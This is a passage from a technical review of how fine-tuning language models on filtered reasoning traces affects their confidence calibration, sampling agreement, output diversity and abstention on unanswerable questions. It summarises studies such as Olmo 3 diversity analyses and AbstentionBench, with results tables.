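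For the model that learned from filtered traces, confidence was most useful when averaged over a sliding window of tokens. Li and colleagues stopped a trace when this average fell below a threshold. When they cut the number of tokens to 30% in this way, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.9% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 68.5% to 73.2% on MATH500. But the model's finished traces all had similar confidence, whether right or wrong. They attribute this to training, which teaches the model to write in a similar, teacher-like way each time.

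The drop from 59.8% to 54.4% may overstate the problem, since voting among a tenth of the traces discards nine-tenths of the votes, which could lower accuracy even if the signal is moderately informative. The drop was also smaller (85.2% to 83.0%) on MATH500, by far the largest of the four benchmarks. Even so, a researcher who tested this model only before or only after reasoning would conclude that fine-tuning on correct traces had left its confidence a poor guide to its accuracy, while one who tested it during reasoning would conclude the opposite.

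### Stated confidence and the model's internal state

A sceptic could argue that these disagreements are mostly measurement error, because a model has one underlying estimate of its chances of being correct and some signals measure it badly. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this by comparing several signals on the same answers from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model.

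They trained a probe, a linear classifier, on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's hidden state just before its answer whether that answer would be correct. They tested it on new TriviaQA questions and on three other sets of factual questions. The table shows ECE, with the average over the other three sets in the last column.

| Confidence signal | TriviaQA | Other factual questions |
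|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.251 | 0.695 |
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled using TriviaQA answers | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.015 | 0.056 |

The probe had an advantage over the model's stated confidence because it learned from labelled answers. The third row shows the stated confidence after a correction that also uses labelled TriviaQA answers, which removes this advantage. The correction works about as well as the probe on TriviaQA but much worse elsewhere. The model's hidden state therefore contained information about its accuracy that was missing from its stated confidence.

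Xi and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning on reasoning traces would bring that information out. They fine-tuned the pretrained base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on traces sampled from the reasoning model, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence. They did not filter the traces for correct answers. When they left the stated confidences unchanged, the new model learned the reasoning model's overconfidence along with its reasoning. Its ECE was 0.159 on TriviaQA and 0.522 on the other questions, only slightly better than the reasoning model's 0.178 and 0.542.

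In another version, they replaced each number with the probe's score and kept the answers and the rest of the reasoning the same. ECE fell to 0.033 on TriviaQA and 0.129 on the other questions. Accuracy on the other questions was 28.0% with the new numbers and 28.1% with the old ones. So changing only the confidence numbers in the traces turned a badly calibrated model into a fairly well calibrated one, with almost no change in accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) likewise found that calibration training mostly affects how the model's late layers turn an existing signal into a stated number, and leaves the reasoning largely unchanged.

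Training can also make two signals from one response contradict each other. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, which trains only the final confidence number. That number was much better calibrated than the original model's. However, about 22% of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. In 28.0% of these, the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.5% for the original model.

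However, the probe does not capture all the information the model has about its accuracy. Its AUROC was high mainly because it could tell which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.650. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. Some errors did not show up in any signal. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B each multiple-choice question four times, reordering the options each time. When the model chose the same wrong option every time, the probe still gave it an average confidence of 0.67, and all the other signals were about as high or higher.

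## Whether agreement among sampled answers still signals correctness

A model that picks the same wrong option every time gets a perfect agreement score. Agreement is therefore a good confidence score only if such errors are rare, and fine-tuning on filtered traces could make them more common. This training makes repeated samples more alike, even on new questions. The higher agreement is justified if the model has learned to solve those questions, but if it has only become more likely to repeat its usual line of reasoning, agreement will rise on its wrong answers too.

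### Why samples that agree tend to be right

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting over sampled traces in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They argued that agreement is a reason for confidence because a hard problem often has several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty traces are less likely to agree with each other. Without any fine-tuning, voting over 40 samples per question raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a pretrained Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

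Whether agreement signals correctness depends on how scattered the model's mistakes are. Suppose a model is right half the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers. Two samples agree on the right answer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and on some wrong answer with probability 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time. But if every mistake leads to the same wrong answer, the probability of agreeing on a wrong answer is also 0.25, and samples that agree are right only 50% of the time, the same as a single sample.

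In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) grouped the samples by final answer and computed three confidence scores from the groups. The first is the share of samples in the largest group, which is the sampling agreement described earlier. The second is 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. The third is the product of n₁/(n₁ + nⱼ) over all the other groups, where n₁ is the size of the largest group and nⱼ the size of another. For ten samples split 5, 3 and 2, the scores are 0.5, 0.7 and 5/8 × 5/7 = 0.45.

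On GSM8K with 16 samples from the pretrained Mistral-7B, the share of samples that gave the most common answer had a Brier score of 0.185, compared with 0.267 for the self-check probability and 0.399 for the average token probability. The number of distinct answers worked well on GSM8K but badly on a multiple-choice test, where the options limit that number. The share giving the most common answer was the most reliable of the three across settings. Later work often assumes that agreement is calibrated. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), for example, calls built-in calibration a key advantage of majority voting.

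### Estimating agreement from two samples

Sampling dozens of long traces for every question takes a lot of compute. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use less by pooling information across questions. They sample two answers to each calibration question and record only whether they match. One match or mismatch is weak evidence about a single question, but its expected value is the model's true agreement rate, so the average over many questions is informative.

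If the model answers 100 questions with a token-level confidence near 0.9, and a second sample matches the first on 70 of them, the method lowers a confidence of 0.9 to about 0.7. Zollo and colleagues fit this correction with isotonic regression, which produces a curve that never decreases. In another version, they first train a small classifier on the model's hidden state to predict whether a second sample would match. Both versions need only one response to each new question, and neither requires the correct answers.

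The table shows averages over 36 combinations of nine reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions.

| Confidence signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level confidence, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token-level confidence, corrected using pairs of samples | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Classifier trained on pairs of samples | 0.083 | 0.685 |
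| Agreement over 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The lower-compute methods matched the ECE of full sampling but were much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Full agreement was better calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.037) than on factual questions (0.144).

These methods calibrate a model's confidence to its agreement rate, which may differ from its accuracy. Zollo and colleagues express this as an inequality. For answers with confidence c,

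|accuracy − c| ≤ |agreement rate − c| + |accuracy − agreement rate|

Adding calibration questions shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, which is the one that fine-tuning might enlarge. Two of the nine models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but Zollo and colleagues did not compare them with their starting models.

### From a 5–3–2 split to a 9–1–0 split

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions, ten times each, and the samples for every question split 5, 3 and 2 over three answers. After fine-tuning, they split 9, 1 and 0. The agreement score of the most common answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often that answer is right.

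| Situation | Agreement | Favored answer is right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5 | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| After, if the model now solves most of the questions | 0.9 | 88 of 100 | 0.02 |
| After, if the model favors the same answers as before | 0.9 | 50 of 100 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right, but its accuracy on a single attempt improves. If the right answer came second whenever the favored answer was wrong, a single sample was right with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 before fine-tuning and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 afterwards. A developer who measured only the accuracy of single answers would see a gain of ten percentage points and miss the rise in the ECE of agreement from 0 to 0.40.

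Raising the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the power 4.5 and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. This is the same as dividing the logits of the three answers by a temperature of about 0.22. If fine-tuning sharpened the distribution of answers equally on every question, a developer could fit a temperature to reverse it. But the correction requires some disagreement among the sampled answers. Ten identical answers could come from a model that gives the answer a probability of 0.9 or 0.999, and the agreement score is 1 in both cases.

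Something close to the last row happens in deployed models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models by sampling each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The table shows results on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The first two rows compare models on one set of its questions, and the last two compare prompts on another.

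| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer is right | ECE | Errors when agreement is at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct prompt | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 28% |

The larger model's samples agreed with each other more often than the smaller model's but were no more accurate. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement even though at most 30% of the samples were right. The participants wrote their own prompts, so these errors are unlikely to come from the wording of a single prompt, and drawing more samples would not have revealed them. Prompting the smaller model to reason made it more accurate and barely changed its agreement, which lowered the ECE.

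Agreement and correctness were more strongly correlated on AIME problems than on GPQA in all six conditions that Ding tested. Wrong answers can differ from one another far more on AIME than on GPQA, which has four options per question. Ding also found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for certain option positions, and suggests that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's probability on single answers, though the audit did not test this explanation.

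### Training that narrows the range of answers

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) gave early evidence, in *Progress or Regress?*, that repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions makes samples more alike. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reference solutions, then trained it for several rounds on its own correct answers, much as in STaR. At each round, they drew 50 samples per problem and measured the variety of wording, meaning and equations, separately for right and wrong solutions. All three measures fell over the rounds for both groups.

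The worrying finding is that wrong solutions become less varied, because wrong samples that resemble each other are more likely to share an answer. But this is only indirect evidence that wrong answers agree more often, since two solutions can use similar equations and still end in different numbers.

Wu and colleagues also looked at problems that the first fine-tuned model failed and a later model solved, judging each model by its most likely output. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving probability towards answers that the model could already produce. In the example above, this means raising the share of an answer that already had two or three of the ten samples.

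This has a cost for anyone who can check answers automatically. If a user draws N samples and a program can recognize a correct one, what matters is pass@N, the chance that at least one sample is right. For a question that the model solves with probability p, this is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, 2025) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B on MATH problems and measured pass@N on 500 test problems after each pass through the data.

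| Passes through the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy on one attempt rose while the chance of finding a right answer in many attempts fell. If every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, a pass@1 of 7.4% would give a pass@16 of 71%, but the measured pass@16 was 22.9%. After the first pass, the same calculation gave 51%, and the measured value was 30.0%. The model's chances of success had become concentrated on fewer problems.

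Chen and colleagues trace this to overconfidence. The probability the model gave its most likely answer kept rising during training, but by the end only a small share of its highly confident answers were right. Easy problems contributed most to the decline. Near the end of the first pass, training on the easiest MATH problems was already lowering the probability of success over many samples. A correctness filter favors such problems, so it may speed up the decline.

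Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, does not measure calibration. In an example by Chen and colleagues, one model is certain of the right answer to one question and of a wrong answer to another, while a second model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on both. With 16 attempts per question, the first model solves half the questions and the second solves 81% on average. But if the second model puts its remaining 0.9 on a single wrong answer for each question, its majority answer is wrong on both, with an agreement score of about 0.9. The second model is then worse calibrated than the first, though more useful to someone who can check answers.

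To limit the problem, Chen and colleagues train on pass@N directly. For a question with one correct answer, minimizing −log(pass@N) multiplies the usual update by

N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With N = 256, this factor is about 0.21 when p is 0.01 and practically zero when p is 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps pushing p towards 1, whereas this loss stops pushing once 256 attempts would almost certainly include the right answer. The loss reduced the growth in the model's confidence.

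The model in the table was trained on bare answers to MATH problems, without reasoning traces. Zhu and colleagues found that training on bare answers damaged the calibration of agreement far more than training on rationales did, so training on filtered traces may do less damage than the table shows.

### What happened to Olmo 3

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reasoning traces. It studies the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training, so the effect of supervised fine-tuning can be separated from the effects of later stages. One line of models, called Think, was trained from the pretrained base model on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through preference training, in which a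 model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. They deleted the reasoning and used an embedding model to turn the remaining text of each sample into a vector. They measured variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, so it is 0 when all the samples have the same meaning.

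Fine-tuning on the traces removed 62% of the base model's variety on average. The loss ranged from 45% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, to 80% on a news summary task. Preference training then removed another 4% of the original variety, and reinforcement learning restored about 4%. Lowering the base model's temperature from the recommended 1.0 to the 0.6 used in the study reduced its variety by only 11%, so sampling temperature does not explain the loss.

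On GSM8K, fine-tuning removed 64%. Karouzos and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. For 16 samples, it ranges from 1 to 16. The score was 2.1 for the base model, 1.4 after fine-tuning on traces and 1.3 after all the training.

Karouzos and colleagues blame the loss of variety on narrow data, since only two teachers wrote the traces. When the developers fine-tuned the Think model again, on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. But that stage also removed reasoning traces from the data and added new kinds of task, so the number of teachers may not be the cause. Karouzos and colleagues do not mention a correctness filter on the traces and did not compare filtered with unfiltered data, so the 62% cannot be attributed to filtering.

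#### Suppressing the reasoning

The loss of variety might come from the format, if writing out a trace steers every sample to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer directly. They conclude that this did not restore variety on any task. Their GSM8K results support this conclusion for mathematics. The finished model's variety was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, compared with 0.172 for the base model.

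However, their figures for summaries do not fit this conclusion. On a set of Reddit posts, the variety of the finished model's summaries doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got worse, so some of the extra variety may come from poor summaries.

The GSM8K result also shows that variety of text is different from agreement among answers. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, but the measured variety did not change. Two write-ups can be almost identical except that one ends in 400 and the other in 301, so an embedding model may place them close together. A separate measure of whether outputs contradict each other rose from 0.70 to 0.87, so the samples probably disagreed more often and the main measure did not detect the change.

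#### Vanished errors and narrower correct answers

Samples can become more alike because the wrong ones disappear or because the right ones become more similar. In the first case, agreement rises because the model is right more often. To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed variety using only correct samples, on questions with at least two of them. The table compares the base model with the model immediately after fine-tuning on traces. Its last column divides the loss of variety among correct samples by the loss among all samples.

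| Task | Samples that were right | Variety, all samples | Variety, correct samples only | Loss remaining among correct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52% → 92% | 0.172 → 0.061 | 0.135 → 0.060 | 68% |
| MATH algebra | 48% → 76% | 0.146 → 0.054 | 0.119 → 0.051 | 74% |
| MATH geometry | 23% → 50% | 0.198 → 0.107 | 0.145 → 0.080 | 71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 19% → 41% | 0.291 → 0.081 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 66% |
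| IFEval (instructions) | 45% → 78% | 0.349 → 0.191 | 0.333 → 0.180 | 97% |

By this calculation, about 30% of the lost variety in mathematics comes from the model making fewer errors, and the rest comes from correct solutions becoming less varied. Karouzos and colleagues report lower figures for this second part, perhaps because they averaged over several models: 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, 83% on IFEval and under 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. The split is approximate because the base model's correct samples come from a smaller and probably easier set of questions.

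Less variety among correct solutions does not directly change the agreement score, because ten correct solutions to a GSM8K problem all end in the same number, whether they use one method or five. But it weakens the reason for trusting the score, which is that different methods gave the same answer. If a model always uses the same method, its samples will also agree when that method fails. It is unclear how far this applies to Olmo 3, because the study measured only the text after the reasoning, and the deleted traces may have used different methods.

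### Majority voting after fine-tuning

Voting results are more direct evidence about agreement because voting compares final answers. The table shows results for the base model and the finished Think model, with 16 samples per question.

| Task | Model | Samples that were right | Majority answer is right | At least one sample is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 52% | 80.4% | 94.8% |
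| GSM8K | Think | 93% | 93.4% | 94–97% |
| MATH algebra | Base | 48% | 59.4% | 75.6% |
| MATH algebra | Think | 77% | about 77% | 78.8% |
| MATH geometry | Base | 23% | 24.6% | 50.3% |
| MATH geometry | Think | 51% | 55.3% | 59.7% |

On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56.0% for a single answer, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4. Much of the gain from training there resembles the sharpening in the 5–3–2 example. The base model's most common answer was already right on 80% of questions, so always giving that answer would have produced most of the gain. In such a case, sharpening does limited harm to calibration. On the geometry problems, the base model's most common answer was right only a quarter of the time, so sharpening alone would have made the model confidently wrong on most of them. But training more than doubled the accuracy of the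 most common answer, so the Think model's higher agreement came mostly from questions it could now solve.

After training, the model solved a question either almost every time or never. On algebra problems where at least one sample was right, about 98% of the Think model's samples were right, compared with 63% of the base model's. On the remaining 21% of algebra problems, all 16 samples were wrong. Agreement will still be an excellent signal of correctness if the wrong answers to each of those problems vary, but it will be near 1 on right and wrong answers alike if they coincide. Karouzos and colleagues did not report how those answers were distributed. The MATH results may also be inflated, because the fine-tuning data overlapped with 10% to 15% of the text in these test problems.

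Another comparison suggests that sampled wrong answers sometimes agree. The Think model without its reasoning and a model trained from the base with reinforcement learning alone both solved about 49% of the algebra problems. Majority voting added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the other, whose correct solutions were twice as varied. The two were about equally accurate before voting, but the model trained on traces had a wrong majority answer more often. It was answering in a format it had not trained for, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of training on traces.

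On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, voting lowered the Think model's accuracy from 8.6% for single answers to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues say that a loss of variety amplifies errors when the most common answer is wrong. But voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so the popularity of the misconception probably matters more than fine-tuning does.

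### Agreement before and after fine-tuning

No published study appears to have measured the ECE of sampling agreement before and after a single round of RFT. The closest experiments had mixed results. Yeom and colleagues found that three rounds of STaR made agreement on MATH worse calibrated for the two largest Qwen models but not for the other four models. Zhu and colleagues found that agreement became better calibrated after training on a teacher's filtered rationales, though most of the improvement came from one dataset.

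Wang, Song and colleagues offer a weaker comparison, between pretrained models and instruct versions that were not trained specifically on filtered traces. On GSM8K, the ECE of agreement was 0.148 for the pretrained Mistral-7B and 0.163 for its instruct version. For the larger Mixtral-8×7B, it was 0.173 for the pretrained model and 0.085 for the instruct version. But they used different prompts for the two groups and sampled the pretrained models at a temperature of 0.6 and the instruct models at 1.0, and a higher temperature lowers agreement regardless of training.

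A direct test would sample both models at the same temperature on questions that neither had trained on, and report how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement. It would also need a control model trained on unfiltered traces, because confidence scores can change quickly during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, Welch and colleagues used a ranking measure, the prediction rejection ratio, that fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next.

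## Confidence on questions that are too hard or have no answer

Users depend most on a model's confidence when the model cannot answer correctly. The model may not have learned the necessary fact, or the problem may be too hard for it. A calibrated model would have low confidence in a partly learned fact or an unreliable solution. Other questions have no answer, such as how many numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 5 when the user doesn't specify which numbers to count. Every definite answer to such a question is wrong, so the model should abstain.

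Abstention depends on confidence, but the two can change separately. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.3. Training could make it abstain less often by raising its confidence, or by lowering the threshold to 0.1 while its confidence stays the same. Only the rise in confidence harms calibration. A count of abstentions is therefore indirect evidence of calibration unless researchers also record the model's confidence in its new answers.

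A correctness filter discards traces that end in "I don't know" when the question has a known answer, so training lowers the probability of such endings, just as it does for wrong answers. A question with no answer has no reference answer to match, so it enters the training set only if the developer makes "this cannot be answered" the correct response.

### Facts the model never learned

Distilled models had lower ECE than instruct models on reasoning benchmarks, but Zeng and colleagues found that they had higher ECE on two sets of factual questions. SimpleQA has short questions with one factual answer each, and FreshQA asks about facts that can change and includes some questions with false premises. The table shows results for the same Qwen models as before, with the instruct model first.

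| Benchmark | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 14 billion | 6.0% → 5.7% | 0.625 → 0.719 | 0.622 → 0.613 |
| SimpleQA | 32 billion | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |
| FreshQA | 14 billion | 38.3% → 32.2% | 0.436 → 0.523 | 0.726 → 0.754 |
| FreshQA | 32 billion | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |

ECE was higher for the distilled model in every row, and with the other two prompts Zeng and colleagues tried. AUROC hardly changed on SimpleQA and rose slightly on FreshQA. The distilled models were therefore more overconfident overall, but their confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as before.

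The fine-tuned models also almost stopped declining to answer. Across both sets, about 4,900 questions in total, the smaller model went from declining 1,136 questions to 102, and the larger one from 2,492 to 76. The prompt asked for a best guess, so a model that always guesses is following instructions, but it should give its weakest guesses very low confidence.

#### The effect of scoring only attempted questions

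ECE here is calculated only on attempted questions. The larger instruct model skipped about half of them, presumably those it was least sure of, while the distilled model attempted nearly all. To correct for this difference, Zeng and colleagues separated the questions that both models attempted from those that only the distilled model attempted. The table pools both factual sets.

| Questions | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
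|---|---|---|---|
| Both models attempted | 14 billion | 12.5% → 10.5% | 0.598 → 0.692 |
| Both models attempted | 32 billion | 17.4% → 17.5% | 0.591 → 0.640 |
| Only the distilled model attempted | 14 billion | 2.4% | 0.718 |
| Only the distilled model attempted | 32 billion | 3.7% | 0.717 |

On the shared questions, ECE still rose by 0.094 for the smaller model and 0.049 for the larger one. Weighting the two groups by size gives total rises of roughly 0.10 and 0.09, respectively. The selection effect thus explains little of the smaller model's rise but nearly half of the larger model's.

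The instruct model was right to skip the questions it did. The larger distilled model correctly answered 17.5% of the questions both models attempted, but only 3.7% of those the instruct model skipped. It attempted at least 2,416 extra questions, which added about 90 right answers and more than 2,300 wrong ones.

A lower threshold for answering cannot be the whole explanation, because the distilled model also stated high confidence in these extra answers. With an accuracy of 3.7% and an ECE of 0.717, its average confidence must have been between 0.68 and 0.75. On the shared questions it was at most 0.82, so the model was at most slightly less sure of the questions the instruct model had skipped.

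These students started from pretrained base models, which may never have learned to decline. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested two students that started from instruct models. OpenThinker2-32B declined 43 questions, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492. R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 78, while its instruct counterpart declined 1,107. Fine-tuning on traces apparently removed the tendency to decline that these models had learned in earlier training.

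Yoon and colleagues' distilled model was well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it answered about 73% of questions correctly. This is compatible with overconfidence on harder questions, because a model that gives most factual answers a confidence of 70% to 80% will look well calibrated on TriviaQA and very overconfident on SimpleQA, where it is right 7% of the time.

Further reinforcement learning on mathematics brought the larger model's ECE on SimpleQA back to 0.624, about the same as the instruct model's, but the larger model declined even fewer questions than before, 63 over both sets. The smaller model's ECE fell only from 0.719 to 0.705 after further training on code.

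### Problems beyond the model's skill

Gani and colleagues measured accuracy and decisiveness (how assertive a trace sounds) on benchmarks of very different difficulty. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B.

| Benchmark | Student's accuracy | Student's decisiveness | QwQ-32B's accuracy | QwQ-32B's decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
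| Legal reasoning | 76.2% | 0.67 | 82.3% | 0.62 |
| Multi-step reasoning about stories | 63.9% | 0.67 | 65.3% | 0.54 |
| AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 | 86.9% | 0.75 |
| SuperGPQA | 40.4% | 0.74 | 46.7% | 0.68 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.3% | 0.68 | 11.2% | 0.55 |

The student answered 6.3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, yet its traces sounded as decisive (0.68) as on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time. The average decisiveness of a trace's steps need not match accuracy, because a trace can contain many correct steps and still end in a wrong answer. But it should probably be lower on questions the student almost always gets wrong. The comparison does not include the student's starting model, so it cannot show whether training on traces caused the problem.

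#### Deeper reasoning and wrong answers

Reasoning for longer could help a model notice that a problem is too hard for it, or strengthen its belief in a mistaken solution. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested this with confidence stated as a number. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, which they describe as models that learned multi-step reasoning through reinforcement learning. None of the four was distilled from another model's traces as the R1-Distill models were, and DeepSeek-R1 was the teacher for those models. The results therefore apply to trace distillation only by analogy.

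All four models were generally overconfident, often giving wrong answers more than 85% confidence. Across five benchmarks, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini. A model that gives the same high confidence on every benchmark would have a correlation of exactly −1. Five benchmarks are a small sample, but the pattern resembles that of the distilled models, whose confidence also changed little with difficulty.

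Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. The effect on calibration depended on whether the extra reasoning helped the models answer correctly. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more.

On questions the models got wrong at every reasoning setting, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From the low to the high setting, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This subset excludes questions on which more reasoning corrected a wrong answer, so the rise does not show that deeper reasoning is harmful overall. But it is a problem for users, who cannot know in advance which questions are in this group.

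The direct evidence on a distilled student is more favorable, since Yoon and colleagues' model became better calibrated as its traces got longer. However, their factual questions were much easier than SimpleQA's.

Mei and colleagues also gave a model's trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, a neutral request to reconsider raised ECE on SimpleQA, while an instruction to look for flaws lowered it. That instruction helped o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident. Hiding the original confidence score made the second copy more cautious.

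The neutral version resembles the two-round prompt that Zeng and colleagues used. On SimpleQA, the second round lowered their larger instruct model's ECE from 0.623 to 0.506 but raised the distilled model's from 0.702 to 0.725. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Asking the distilled models for a second look, without asking them to find mistakes, therefore did not make them more careful about facts they had not learned.

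### Questions with the information removed

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of unanswerable questions, with more than 35,000 from 20 datasets. They include questions about the future, questions with false premises and questions that depend on personal opinion. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues made their own unanswerable questions from GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics subjects in MMLU. They picked problems that describe a situation before asking a question, then made a second version of each by deleting everything before the final question. They used the complete versions to test accuracy and the shortened ones to test abstention.

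One shortened GSM8K problem asks only how many bolts something takes in total. Another, from MMLU, asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding when it is 3 meters above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or the speed of its base. The questions also include UMWP, an existing set of unanswerable word problems.

A response counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses real uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The table compares two students with the instruct models they started from. The second student, s1.1, is a later version of s1.

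| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention dropped by an average of 24%, which is in percentage points because it is the average of drops of 0.20 and 0.28. Relative to their starting models, the students lost 30% and 39% of their abstentions. Because this test compares each student with its own starting checkpoint, it isolates the effect of fine-tuning better than comparisons between instruct models and students fine-tuned from base models.

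The students also abstained less on the questions in mathematics and science, the subjects for which developers mainly train reasoning models. Before distillation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct correctly answered more than 97% of the complete problems in GSM8K and UMWP. Distillation greatly reduced its abstentions on these sets without improving its accuracy, which fell slightly.

#### Doubt in the trace, certainty in the answer

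The students' reasoning often identified the problem. On the ladder question, s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing, then tried several lengths, none of which gave a listed option, and picked an option anyway. On the bolts question, it wrote that it needed more context, then referred to a nonexistent earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

Kirichenko and colleagues normally graded only the final answer, but in a further test they also graded the trace. Recall rose because the traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than the answers did. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, fell because models such as s1.1 also express doubt while solving problems that have answers. Hesitation in a trace is therefore a noisy sign that a question is unanswerable.

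Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not improve its abstention recall. Its traces were cut off after at most 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, and it then had to answer. As the limit rose, accuracy on complete problems improved, while recall stayed about the same on GSM8K and fell on UMWP. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed a similar trend on GPQA and MMLU. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, with recall on GPQA of 0.63, 0.78 and 0.60 at low, medium and high effort. Over all 20 datasets, o1's recall was 0.66, the same as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's, so strong reasoning does not have to come with poor abstention.

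A system prompt that told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear raised recall in both reasoning and instruct models. Models may therefore fail partly because their threshold for abstaining is too high, rather than because they cannot notice that something is missing.

### Possible faults in the measurement

#### The automatic judge

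Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators 88% of the time on responses from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Neither is a reasoning model, so the classifier may be less accurate on the students' responses.

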